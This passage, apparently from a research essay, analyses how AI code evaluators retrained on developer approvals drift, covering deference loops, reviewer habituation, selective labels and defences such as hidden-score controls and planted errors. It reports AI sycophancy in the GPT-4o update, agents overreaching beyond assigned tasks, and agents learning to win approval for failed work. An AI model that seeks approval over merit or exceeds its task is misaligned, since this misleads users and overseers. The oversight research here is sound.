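If retraining does not change a score f, then (1 + d)f = s + c · f, so the fixed point is s/(1 + d − c). Subtracting the fixed point from both sides of the update shows that each round multiplies the error by c/(1 + d). Retraining therefore settles when c is between −(1 + d) and 1 + d. If c is negative, a high score makes developers more suspicious, and the scores alternate above and below the fixed point as they approach it.

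If a kind of change has s = 0.3 and the first evaluator scores it 0, then with c = 0.6 and no penalty, the first six weekly scores are 0, 0.30, 0.48, 0.59, 0.65 and 0.69, and later scores approach 0.75. The table compares this case with others.

| Feedback strength c | Penalty d | Fixed point for s = 0.3 | Initial error left after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | none |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.2% |
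| 0.6 | 0 | 0.75 | 8% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1% |

Stronger feedback raises the fixed point and slows the approach to it. Removing nine-tenths of the error takes 22 rounds at c = 0.9 and about 230 at c = 0.99, or more than four years of weekly retraining. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) adds that the corresponding constant in the general theory determines whether a model can attach valid error margins to its predictions.

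Whether 0.75 is too high depends on how developers use the score. They might approve 30% of such changes without seeing a score, and more when one is displayed. More than half of the 75% would then be due to the evaluator's own score. Or they might approve 75% unaided and, when they see a score, give it a weight of 0.6 and their own judgement a weight of 0.4. The persistent signal is again 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 and the weekly scores are the same, but in this case retraining has recovered the developers' own opinion. The ordinary log can't distinguish the two cases, but hiding the score from a random group of developers for a week would, because that group would approve about 30% of these changes in the first case and 75% in the second.

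If feedback is stronger for some kinds of change than for others, it can alter how they rank. For example, developers may read short changes closely but rely on the score for long ones. Suppose a short change has s = 0.5 and c = 0.2, and a long one has s = 0.4 and c = 0.5. Without a penalty, their fixed points are 0.63 and 0.80, so the long change ends up with the higher score even though its persistent signal is weaker. A penalty of d = 2 would put the short change ahead again, at 0.18 to 0.16, but the scores would then be so close that ordinary noise could reverse their order.

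### Strong feedback

An approval rate cannot exceed 1, so on this scale a feedback strength above 1 can hold over only part of the range. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of approval divided by the chance of rejection, have no such ceiling. A value of 0 means an even chance, and positive values mean approval is more likely. Hedwig's w·x + b is a log-odds score. Hardt shows that if the log-odds of approval equal s + c · f, with f also in log-odds, retraining with the usual loss for yes-or-no data follows the same rule as before, without the penalty.

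Suppose that s = 0.3 and c = 1.1 on this scale, and that the first evaluator gives approval an even chance. The log-odds rise from 0 to 0.30, 0.63 and 0.99 over the first three rounds, and their distance from the fixed point at −3 grows by 10% a round. The predicted probability of approval rises from 50% to 86% after five rounds and 99% after ten. The developers' approval rate rises with it, so the predictions still look accurate.

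Engineers can stop this by shrinking the scores. Dividing each retrained score by 1.5, which is what a penalty of d = 0.5 does under squared loss, multiplies the error by 1.1/1.5 = 0.73 each round. The fixed point is then 0.3/(1.5 − 1.1) = 0.75 in log-odds, or a 68% chance of approval. Hardt recommends d = 2c under squared loss as a safe choice for positive feedback of any strength, because each round then removes more than half of the error.

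Regularisation, which normally keeps a model from fitting noise, here weakens the feedback loop, but it also means that a score no longer predicts how often developers approve a change. In the last row of the table, the evaluator gives 0.33 to changes that developers approve half the time. A company that merges everything above 0.90 would have to set a new threshold. It could also convert the scores to s, because s = (1 + d − c) · f at the fixed point, which here gives 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.3. For judging code, s is usually more useful than the unpenalised fixed point because it leaves out the evaluator's own influence. The penalty also pulls every score toward 0, which means certain rejection on one scale and an even chance on the other, so an operator may prefer to pull scores toward those of a trusted earlier evaluator.

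Companies that only need a ranking can instead rescale all the scores by a common factor after each round to keep their overall size constant. Hardt proves that the scores then come to line up with s, however strong the positive feedback is. If feedback is nine times as large as the persistent signal, the mismatch (measured by the tangent of half the angle between the scores and s) falls by at least a tenth each round, so it would take at most 22 weekly rounds to fall to a tenth of its initial size. But this proof assumes that feedback is equally strong for all kinds of change. Hardt's extension to uneven feedback assumes that feedback leaves the relative sizes of the persistent signal intact, and developers who rely on the score mainly for long changes would violate that assumption.

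### Estimating the feedback strength

All these remedies require some idea of c, and Hardt shows that three successive versions of the evaluator are enough to find it. In the example with s = 0.3, the scores were 0, 0.30 and 0.48, so the steps were 0.30 and 0.18. Since s is the same in both rounds, it cancels when successive scores are subtracted, and the ratio of the second step to the first is c/(1 + d). With d = 0, c = 0.18/0.30 = 0.6. The persistent signal is then 0.30 − 0.6 × 0 = 0.3 and the fixed point is 0.75, which an operator can calculate without waiting for retraining to settle.

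In practice, noise limits this estimate. If 400 reviewed changes of this kind arrive each week, chance alone moves the difference between two weekly approval rates by about 0.035. That is small compared with a step of 0.30, but almost as large as the step of 0.04 from the fifth score to the sixth. The estimate is therefore most reliable soon after a large change to the evaluator, or when engineers combine many kinds of reviewed change, as Hardt's full formula does.

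The method also fails if s or c changes between rounds. If s rises from 0.30 to 0.36 after the first round because the agents have started writing better code, the scores become 0, 0.30 and 0.54, and the ratio of the steps is 0.8. The operator would predict a fixed point of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, which is impossible for an approval rate. The true fixed point is 0.9. A change in c can instead make the estimate of c too low. If the evaluator starts at 0.50 and c falls from 0.6 to 0.5 because developers come to trust it less, the scores go from 0.50 to 0.60 and stay there. The estimate of c is then zero, although half of each score still feeds into the approvals. Comparing developers who see different scores for the same kind of change in the same week avoids this problem, because s and c are the same for both groups.

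### When the outside world moves too

Approvals usually change for reasons unrelated to the evaluator. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) splits each round's data into a share that responds to the model and a share that doesn't, and lets the second share vary over time. The unresponsive share weakens the feedback loop, so if it is always at least a quarter of the data, the theorem's limit on sensitivity rises by a third.

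The company could create such a share by hiding scores from a quarter of its developers. At c = 0.6, this would reduce the effective feedback strength to 0.45. If unaided developers approve 30% of the changes, the fixed point drops from 0.75 to 0.55. If they approve 75%, it stays at 0.75, as it should. In both cases the scores settle faster, with under 2% of the initial error left after five rounds. This is one of the few measures that help whichever account of the developers is right, and its only drawback is that the developers without scores lose the time the scores would have saved them.

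When the stable point moves, retraining has to follow it. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss from following is at most proportional to the starting error plus the total distance the stable point travels. Retraining on the latest data therefore works well if outside change is slow and badly if it is fast and erratic. Feedback increases the lag. If s rises by 0.01 a week, an evaluator with no feedback trails its target by 0.01. With c = 0.6, the target moves by 0.025 a week and the evaluator trails it by about 0.06, or two and a half weeks.

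An evaluator that updates after every answer faces a related trade-off between settling and adapting to change. Hardt analyses a linear model that takes one small step per example. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the model converges to the fixed point. If their size is constant, it keeps moving around the fixed point, at a distance that depends on the step size and the noise in the answers. Shrinking steps would work well if nothing else changed, but after a year they would be too small for the evaluator to adapt to a new programming language.

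### Stability without the classical conditions

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo prove a form of stability without assuming anything about how people respond. Their result holds even with cutoffs, strong feedback and changes in what the agents submit. But it applies to a mixture of versions rather than a single one. The company keeps every version it has trained and picks one at random to score each code change. The mixture is stable if no single evaluator would have predicted the resulting approvals better on average.

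The proof relies on regret, which is the total loss of the versions the company deployed, each measured on its own round's data, minus the total loss that the best single evaluator would have had on the same data. An online algorithm, which learns from data as they arrive, has "no regret" if its regret divided by the number of rounds falls toward zero. Mathematicians have long known algorithms that achieve this even when an adversary chooses each round's data after seeing the current model. Developers who react to the scores can do no more damage than such an adversary, so the guarantee also holds for them. The rest of the proof shows that random variation in the samples averages out.

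If the loss is strongly convex, retraining on the whole history rather than the last week is one such algorithm. After T rounds, the mixture's shortfall from perfect stability is at most a constant times (log T + 1)/T. If the loss is convex but has flat parts, gradient descent (small steps down the slope of the loss) gives a bound that shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√T. In the cutoff example, retraining on the latest round made the forecast alternate between 1 and 0. Retraining on the full history moves it toward 1/2, which is also the optimum.

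Training on the full history slows convergence in cases where training on the latest data would also settle. Under Hardt's formula with c = 0.6, five rounds of training on the latest week leave 8% of the initial error, while five rounds on all approvals since the start leave 34%. With all approvals, 14% would still remain after a year of weekly rounds. Hardt finds a similar slowdown for language models trained on a growing pool of real text and their own output. Pooling worked best with a fixed gold model and steadies a loop with a cutoff, but it also preserves the influence of a bad first evaluator for a long time. An operator therefore has a reason to pool if scores alternate from week to week, but would do better with recent data if they creep in a single direction.

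The other paper by Farina and Perdomo reduces the number of deployments needed. Their method takes a number roughly proportional to the number of weights times the logarithm of the accuracy wanted, and they prove that no method can do much better when high accuracy is needed. For Hedwig, which has 13 feature weights and a constant, an accuracy of 0.01 would take about 65 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. A language model with billions of weights would need far too many deployments for the method to be practical. The paper also shows that a mixture is unnecessary if the classical conditions hold, even with ε exactly at the limit γ/β. In that case, engineers can average the weights of the versions in the mixture that the method produces to get a single stable evaluator.

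A random mixture would be awkward for most companies, because the same code change might merge on one draw and wait for a developer on another, and the difference would be hard to explain to the developer. The result matters more as reassurance that ordinary learning algorithms need not become unstable when people react to them. It extends to developers whose reactions depend on every version they have seen, for instance because they slowly tire of checking. But it then guarantees only that no fixed evaluator would have fitted the actual approvals better. It does not cover what developers would have approved had they never become tired, and Farina and Perdomo leave open when a stable solution is also optimal.

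### What the scores settle on

Hardt concludes from the mathematics that repeated retraining, with suitable regularisation or rescaling, will eventually rank items by quality even if a click depends 90% on where a platform displays an item and only 10% on the item's quality. For an evaluator, this would mean that hurried developers who mostly follow its scores do little lasting harm, as long as their answers still reflect some judgement of their own.

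The proof requires every kind of item to keep appearing with a label. Hardt's evaluator fits each kind of change separately, so the result stays the same if one kind becomes a hundred times rarer, but a kind that disappears from the labelled data has no new average to fit. At the coding company, about 6,000 changes a week merge without a developer's answer. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that one round of training on only accepted items can miss the result of training on all items by as much as the model's range allows, even if the scores influence nobody.

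The persistent signal s includes any lasting preference that developers have, good or bad, so the optimistic conclusion is also wrong to equate it with quality. For example, developers who see no scores might approve short changes 10 percentage points more often than equally good long ones. If developers average their own judgement with the score, the evaluator settles on the same gap of 0.10. If the score adds to their own inclination, with c = 0.6, the gap grows to 0.25. The evaluator drifts a little further towards this larger gap each week and then stops, so an operator who watches only for movement would take the later weeks as a sign of health. Starting again with a blank evaluator would not help, because retraining would lead it back to the same scores.

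## What approvals measure and how they pull the standard

Retraining settles on whatever the approvals consistently reflect, so an operator needs to know what influences them. A developer may approve a code change because it is good, because they like that kind of change for an unrelated reason, because they are following the evaluator's score, or because they clicked in a hurry.

### The make-up of an approval

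Hardt treats the persistent signal s as a single quantity. The following extension, which is new here and does not appear in Hardt's paper, splits it into merit and bias:

approval of x = m(x) + b(x) + c(x) · f(x) + noise.

Merit, m, is the part of the approval rate that a change deserves under the intended standard. Bias, b, is a lasting tendency to approve changes of this kind more or less often than they deserve. Deference, c · f, is the part that comes from developers following the score f. Its strength, c, may differ between kinds of change, as Hardt also allows. Noise is chance variation between reviews.

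Collecting more reviews reduces the random error in an approval rate but not the bias. A rate based on 400 reviews has a standard error of about 0.025, and one based on 40,000 has a standard error of about 0.0025. A bias of 0.1 is the same in both cases, so more data increases the evaluator's confidence in an estimate that is still wrong.

Retraining can also enlarge the bias if the score adds to developers' own inclination. In the earlier example, a preference for short changes grew from 0.10 to 0.25 this way. Without a penalty, the fixed point is (m + b)/(1 − c), so at c = 0.6 a bias of b = 0.1 contributes 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The contribution is 0.10 after one round, 0.16 after two and 0.20 after three. More rounds bring it closer to 0.25 and never remove it, because developers add the same bias to each week's approvals and also respond to the bias already in the score.

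Merit grows by the same factor of 2.5. If c is the same for every kind of change, bias therefore distorts the ranking no more than it distorted the raw approvals. The harm comes from fixed thresholds. Suppose two kinds of change both have m = 0.28, and developers have a bias of 0.1 toward one of them. Without feedback, they would score 0.28 and 0.38, and developers would see both. At c = 0.6, the scores approach 0.70 and 0.95, and if they start from zero, the favoured kind passes the 0.90 threshold in the sixth round. Setting d = c in Hardt's penalty prevents this growth by making the fixed point equal to s. But the penalty shrinks merit and bias by the same proportion, so the original bias of 0.1 remains.

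When c varies, retraining can also change the ranking, as shown earlier, even between kinds of change that developers like equally. If two kinds both have s = 0.3, but c is 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other, the formula puts their fixed points at 0.375 and 1.5. An approval rate cannot exceed 1, so the second score stops there. Starting from zero, it goes 0.30, 0.54, 0.73, 0.89 and 1.00, and in the fifth week such changes begin to merge without review. Because s is the same for both kinds, the evaluator now ranks them by how readily approvers defer.

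Developers probably defer most on the changes they find hardest to judge, such as long ones or ones in an unfamiliar programming language. Deference also varies between people. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants corrected labels that an AI system had suggested for tables of emissions data. Those with a more favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected, although the task had objective answers. The accuracy of the suggestions on the first three screens did not affect how participants handled the next seven. Their deference therefore depended partly on their existing attitudes, so a company that routes one kind of change to its AI enthusiasts may raise c for that kind.

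Hardt's method of comparing successive versions can recover c and s from the log, but an operator needs evidence from outside the approvals to separate m from b, no matter how many rounds there are.

### Reviewers who approve more as they go

Bias toward approval may also grow as people review more. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written code changes in public repositories during the first seven months of 2025. They divided each person's reviews, 11,429 in all, into tenths from earliest to latest. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and most of the other reviews only left comments. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

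Individual reviewers varied a good deal around the average. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

Reviewers did not become more lenient toward human-written code. In January their approval rate was 37.8% for human changes and 30.7% for agents' changes in the same repositories. By June the rate for human changes had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents. It fell again to 22.2% in July, but that figure is based on only 207 reviews. The comparison is between whole groups because too few people had reviewed enough of both kinds for Yu and colleagues to track individual reviewers.

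The rise has two main possible explanations. Reviewers may have become habituated, meaning they stopped looking closely at something familiar, or their trust may have been justified because the agents' code was good or getting better. Yu and colleagues lean toward habituation because comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most (a rank correlation of −0.56). But better code would also bring more approvals and fewer comments, since a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to comment on. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute to longer queues, but the data do not record how long anyone spent reading.

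They also fitted a model for each reviewer that included both experience and calendar date, and found that experience accounted for the rise. But a person's later reviews always have later dates, and some reviewers had only ten reviews, so the two effects are hard to separate reliably. All the main agents were updated in 2025, and reviewers would have used the improved versions as they gained experience.

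*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviews, tested whether the comments had become less informative as well as rarer. It found no steady decline in variety of vocabulary, technical detail or two other measures. This counts somewhat against the habituation account, because habituated reviewers' comments might have been expected to grow vaguer. The follow-up confirmed the rise in approvals but described it as small compared with the differences between reviewers (0.25 standard deviations).

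Neither study measured code quality, but other studies have followed agents' merged changes from the same dataset. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted how many were reverted, or undone, within 90 days.

| Author of the change | Reverted within 90 days | Rise in reviewers' approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 11.5% | not measured per reviewer |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 9.1 points |
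| Devin | 14.5% | 3.8 points |
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 1.8 points |

The last column comes from *Habituation at the Gate*. Approval rose least for Codex, though it should have risen most if reviewers had been learning from results. It rose most for Copilot, whose code did about as well as human code. This is some evidence against justified trust as the explanation. However, the Codex figure comes from only 51 reviewers, and its margin of error runs from −6.4 to 9.6 points. Those reviewers also started out more approving of Codex than other reviewers were of Copilot. Kraishan gives only one revert rate per agent for the whole period, so the data cannot show whether an agent's code improved, and the rates cover only changes that had passed review.

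Other evidence about merged code is mixed. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 854,139 added lines and found that code from agents working under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, went unmodified for longer than human code. That is a good sign, though code also survives when nobody looks at it. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automatic code checker on 1,210 agent bug fixes and concluded that getting merged is not a reliable sign of quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes meant to make software faster and found no link between including a test and getting merged. Most of the merged fixes had tests that the unfixed code would also have passed. In the five repositories that paper examined, reviewers other than the author approved 35% of agents' changes and 53% of human ones, so the preference for agents' code that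 *Habituation at the Gate* found by June 2025 is not universal.

On this evidence, reviewers may have been right to treat Copilot's code much like human code, but nothing shows that agents improved enough to justify the whole rise of 14.5 points. An evaluator retrained on such reviews should follow a rise in merit, but if only bias rose, then at c = 0.6 a rise of 0.145 in the persistent signal would eventually raise the evaluator's scores by 0.36.

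### Why practitioners approve

People's own accounts of their approvals support the habituation reading in at least some cases. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. The researchers asked about permission requests, in which an agent asks whether it may run a command or change a file. Of the 107 people who answered these questions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved by default. Just under half said they read requests carefully. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another, with three hours to deliver something, planned to read nothing and test the result afterwards.

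Respondents were describing their own behaviour and may well overstate their care. The survey also measured opinions at a single time, so it cannot show how much anyone's behaviour changed. About three-quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they look harder at unexpected ones. This suggests that routine-looking requests get the least attention, so an agent's mistake is most likely to earn an undeserved approval when it resembles ordinary work.

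About half of the respondents check the result once the agent has finished, so a quick approval may reflect a plan to inspect the work later rather than carelessness. The log still records it as a favourable judgment of the action. Rejections are ambiguous too, since a person may object to one command or to the agent's whole approach. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, which applies directly to systems like Hedwig that learn from each approval or rejection.

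A log can contain many bad approvals even when every one is an explicit click. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. These participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. The agent carried out 148 overreaching actions in this group, and participants had just approved 133 of them.

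An evaluator trained on that log would learn that users welcome overreach. Some participants may have been happy with the extra actions, since Yan defined overreach by the assigned task rather than by what each person wanted. Merit and approval can differ even when the approver is content, which is another reason to keep them separate.

### Thanks for failed work

Many systems have no clicks to learn from and must infer approval from what users say. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this in 127 simulated deployments lasting from several days to a year. In each, a small language model agent did 30 tasks a day. A judge chose which attempts were good enough to learn from, and the agent trained on those overnight.

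The overnight training changed only the agent's model. The judge that read users' reactions was a separate, frozen model, so these experiments are good evidence about what an agent learns from approvals, but they cannot show an evaluator drifting. In many other deployments, the agent judged its own work, so the judge changed along with it.

Most deployments took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the simulated users knew whether a purchase was right. When the judge saw the true outcome, the agent's exam score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. One version of the reaction-reading judge did much worse, because it treated polite thanks as a sign of success even when the user had given up. In one case, it gave its top score to the reaction of a user who warmly thanked the agent for trying and left, although the agent had bought nothing. Three of the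 five deployments with this judge collapsed after the first night, and their agents mostly stopped completing purchases.

Kongsilp then built a judge that first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 15.8%. Kongsilp designed it after seeing the earlier failures and tested it on the same kind of simulated user, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. Four of its five deployments stayed near the level of the true-outcome judge for two weeks. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of their lessons were still correct. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 under the true-outcome judge, but Kongsilp did not establish that having fewer attempts to learn from caused the decline.

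Interpreting users' reactions more accurately does not help when users do not know what happened. In τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation, customers see the conversation but not the database in which the agent makes its changes. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but in 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons, customers had thanked the agent for tasks it had failed. The larger of the two agents went from passing 23% of its exam tasks to 4% in 30 days. Agents trained on true outcomes also fell, to 13%, so false lessons may not explain the whole decline. With three deployments of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% was not statistically significant.

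Figures from before any training show that thanks can be a misleading sign of success. On retail tasks, the judge inferred approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures. If only one task in ten succeeded, these rates would give 50 approved successes and 54 approved failures per 1,000 tasks, so about half the approvals would be wrong. On airline tasks, the judge inferred approval after 6% of successes and 30% of failures. An evaluator trained on those reactions would learn to rate failure above success. One likely reason is that some airline requests should be refused, and customers seldom give thanks for a refusal. Meta's reward model P[Love] underrated proper refusals for much the same reason.

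Across 97 two-week WebShop deployments, the share of an agent's lessons that came from failed attempts had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its final score. Kongsilp points out that the correlation is partly circular, because a collapsed agent produces little except failures. It weakens to −0.61 without the deployments that learned from true outcomes. The first night gives cleaner evidence because all the agents began at about the same level. Of 20 deployments with a reaction-reading judge, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or less. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

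The deployments in which the agent judged itself come closest to a drifting evaluator. In the first experiment, agents that judged themselves without hearing the user averaged 55 after one week and 27 after two weeks. In a year-long version, where the agent also heard the user's reaction, the average ended at 5. Kongsilp does not show whether the judging or the work deteriorated first. The models had only 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, and a more capable model might judge itself better.

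### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known real case of user approval making a model's behaviour worse involved GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update the company released on April 25 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, trying to please users even when it should not. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

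OpenAI had trained the update on several reward signals, including a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes, which had each looked good separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift.

The checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluation results looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The users' reactions were poor evidence about sycophancy because such trials measure thumbs ratings and preferences, much the same kind of approval that the new reward signal used. A model that had learned to win approval would therefore be expected to pass.

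The case shows that approvals can pull a model away from its intended standard within a single update, but it does not prove that an evaluator drifts over many rounds. OpenAI added a reward signal once, alongside other changes, and does not report repeatedly retraining an evaluator on the results. It also does not say how sycophantic the model would have been without the thumbs data.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) how one round of training can make a model more sycophantic. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief in a share p of its answers before training, and the reward model scores those answers higher than corrections by an average of g. Weak training of strength λ then raises the share by about λ · g · p(1 − p). With p = 0.2 and λ · g = 0.25, sycophantic answers rise from 20% to about 24%. If the model almost never endorses the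 belief before training, p(1 − p) is close to zero and the share barely rises.

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap g to the people who supplied the preferences, because a reward model fitted to raters who favour agreement can learn to favour it too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) starts from the same premise but examines biases that depend on the rater's state rather than on whether an answer agrees with the user. This kind of amplification can occur without deference, even when the reward model is frozen and c is zero, because the agent changes. If a company trains its agents on a learning evaluator's scores, deference can enlarge a bias in the evaluator, and training can then teach the agents to exploit it.

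### Checking the approvals

Before adding an approval to the training data, an operator should check whether the approver could see the outcome, because often they can't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found 31 that involved uninformative approval requests, which showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For instance, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. For code changes, the company could show developers a test that fails without the change and passes with it, and record with each approval whether the developer had such a test. An approval given without one is evidence that the change looked reasonable, but should carry less weight as evidence that it works.

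The log should also record whether the verdict was explicit. Clicks, thanks and silence need separate labels, and silence should not count as approval. Such caution can mean rejecting plain statements of satisfaction. Kongsilp's stricter judge accepted only 59% of them, while its predecessor accepted 70%. Losing labels matters less for the coding company, which has 4,000 reviewed changes a week. But an explicit verdict is not enough by itself, as the 133 approvals in Yan's experiment show.

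The company can measure deference with the test described earlier, by hiding the evaluator's score from some developers. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, warns that a displayed score can anchor human reviewers and recommends randomised interfaces and blind baselines. If the company hides the score on a random 400 of its 4,000 weekly reviews, a difference of more than about five percentage points between the approval rates with and without the score is unlikely to be chance. It would need to pool several weeks of reviews to compare particular kinds of change. The approvals given without the score are also the best ones to train on, since they contain no deference to the current score. An evaluator that learned only from them would have c = 0, and a bias of 0.1 would stay at 0.1.

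Only later outcomes can reduce that remaining bias, by showing which approvals were mistakes. If developers without scores approve short changes more often than long ones, and those short changes later have to be undone more often, the developers are probably holding short changes to a lower standard. The company should check that short changes aren't simply easier to undo. It should also avoid treating changes to the same repository as independent evidence. When Rahman and colleagues treated them as independent, developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across repositories. When they accounted for the dependence, this was true in only three.

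Outcomes take months, so the company also needs a quicker test of whether its reviewers are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in agents' output and counting how many of them reviewers catch. Developers who approve more than they used to but still catch the planted errors probably have good reason to trust the agents. The evaluator should not learn from the labels of developers who miss them. Engineers would need to block the planted changes from merging, since some developers will approve them.

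## How early mistakes become permanent and how to keep them correctable

Checking approvals improves the labels an evaluator receives, but it doesn't help with code changes that nobody looks at. An early mistake can survive any amount of retraining if the items that would expose it are never labeled. It can also survive if the evaluator's own verdict supplies or influences the label, or if the evaluator stores the mistaken verdict and uses it as a precedent.

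### Items that never get a label

Statisticians speak of selective labels when a decision determines which outcomes are observed. For instance, a judge who refuses bail never learns whether the defendant would have reoffended. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained on such records estimates how people would behave given that a judge had already decided to release them, rather than how people in general would behave.

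The coding company has selective labels at the top of its score range, where about 6,000 changes a week merge unread. Hedwig, the system that Shukla and colleagues built, has the same gap because it carries out its highest-scoring actions silently. Suppose the company runs short of reviewers and starts returning every change that scores below 0.50 to the agent unread. This opens a second gap at the bottom, where mistakes are harder to notice, because a bad change that merges may eventually break something, but the only trace of a good change returned unread is that the agent tries something else.

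*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) describes this problem in a medical system that learns from clinicians overriding its recommendations. Once the system rates a recommendation so low that it stops showing it, clinicians can no longer override it, and the system gets no feedback that could show the rating was wrong. The usual indicators still look good, because overrides are rare and the model is internally consistent.

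Valdrighi and colleagues give a small example in which this does as much damage as it possibly can. Items come in two kinds, a familiar kind (x = 1) that makes up a tenth of the total and an unfamiliar kind (x = −1) that makes up the rest. Every item of both kinds is good. The evaluator has a single weight θ, which can lie anywhere from 0 to some ceiling B, and it estimates the chance that an item is good as

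σ(θx) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θx)).

The evaluator accepts an item if its estimate is at least one half. Any positive θ raises the estimate for familiar items and lowers it for unfamiliar ones, so the evaluator rejects nine tenths of the items, all of them good.

If the operator had every label, the average loss would be 0.9 · log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 · log(1 + e^(−θ)). Its slope is σ(θ) − 0.1, which is positive throughout the range, so the best choice is θ = 0. Both kinds then get an estimate of one half, and the evaluator accepts everything. But an evaluator that starts with any positive θ gets labels only for familiar items. Those items are all good, so the loss on them, log(1 + e^(−θ)), keeps falling as θ grows. A single round of retraining moves θ to B, the value in the range farthest from the best choice, and further rounds leave it there. Nobody has changed their behavior in response to the evaluator,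 so the missing labels alone cause this error.

With B = 3, the evaluator ends up giving familiar items a 95% chance of being good and unfamiliar items a 5% chance. Its loss on the labelled items is 0.05, compared with 0.69 at θ = 0, so an operator who saw only those items would think it nearly perfect, but its loss on all items is 2.75.

Valdrighi and colleagues designed the example to be extreme. Its evaluator has only one weight and no constant term, so it cannot rate both kinds of item highly at once. A real evaluator can, and it may generalise correctly from the items it accepts to those it rejects. The example proves that training on accepted items is not guaranteed to work, but it doesn't show that such training usually fails.

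*From Relevance to Execution Utility* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss in a more realistic case. Its gate uses the task and a set of stored instructions to predict whether an AI agent's run will achieve anything, and cancels runs that look useless. A small part of the gate keeps learning from the results. When it learned from every run, including those it would have cancelled, it ranked a useful run above a useless one 74.5% of the time. When it learned only from the runs it allowed, this fell to 55.7%, not much better than chance.

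### Verdicts that turn into labels

When developers don't read the changes an evaluator sends back, the operator may fill the gap in feedback with the evaluator's own verdicts, often by accident. Suppose a company's log records every change sent back unread as a rejection, and it already holds 20 mistaken rejections of a kind of change that appears 200 times a week. If the evaluator sends all of those changes back, the log will hold 220 such rejections after a week, and no developer will have seen any of the additional 200.

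De-Arteaga and colleagues propose doing this deliberately and more carefully with human experts. When a model predicts that experts would let a case through less than 5% of the time, the method records the expected rejection as the outcome, assuming that experts who agree so firmly are probably right. They tested the method on calls to a county's child-maltreatment hotline, where staff learn what happens to a child only if they decide to investigate. The method made little difference on the real records, because staff dismissed few calls with such confidence. In a test with partly artificial outcomes, it corrected a model that had overrated the cases staff always dismissed.

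Whether the method works depends on where the consistency comes from. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave the case of shared misconceptions to later work. An evaluator's consistency is no evidence of knowledge, because the same model will reject the same kind of change every time. Consistency among developers is better evidence, but it is weaker if they all saw the same score before deciding.

Seeing a verdict can strongly influence the people who are supposed to check it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In its main part, groups of five tagged 200 quotations from community conversations in New York with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. A tag counted if three of the five chose it. Groups that worked unaided chose 40% of the tags GPT-4 had proposed, while groups that saw the proposals chose 81% to 87%, depending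 on how the screen displayed them.

The labels also changed GPT-4's measured accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 1 that counts both missed and wrong tags, the same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its proposals. An operator who tested an evaluator on the second kind of label would conclude that it was fairly accurate and have no reason to look for its mistakes. Agreement between approvers would also mislead the operator, since the share of GPT-4's tags that all five workers chose rose from 8% to as much as 38% when they saw its proposals.

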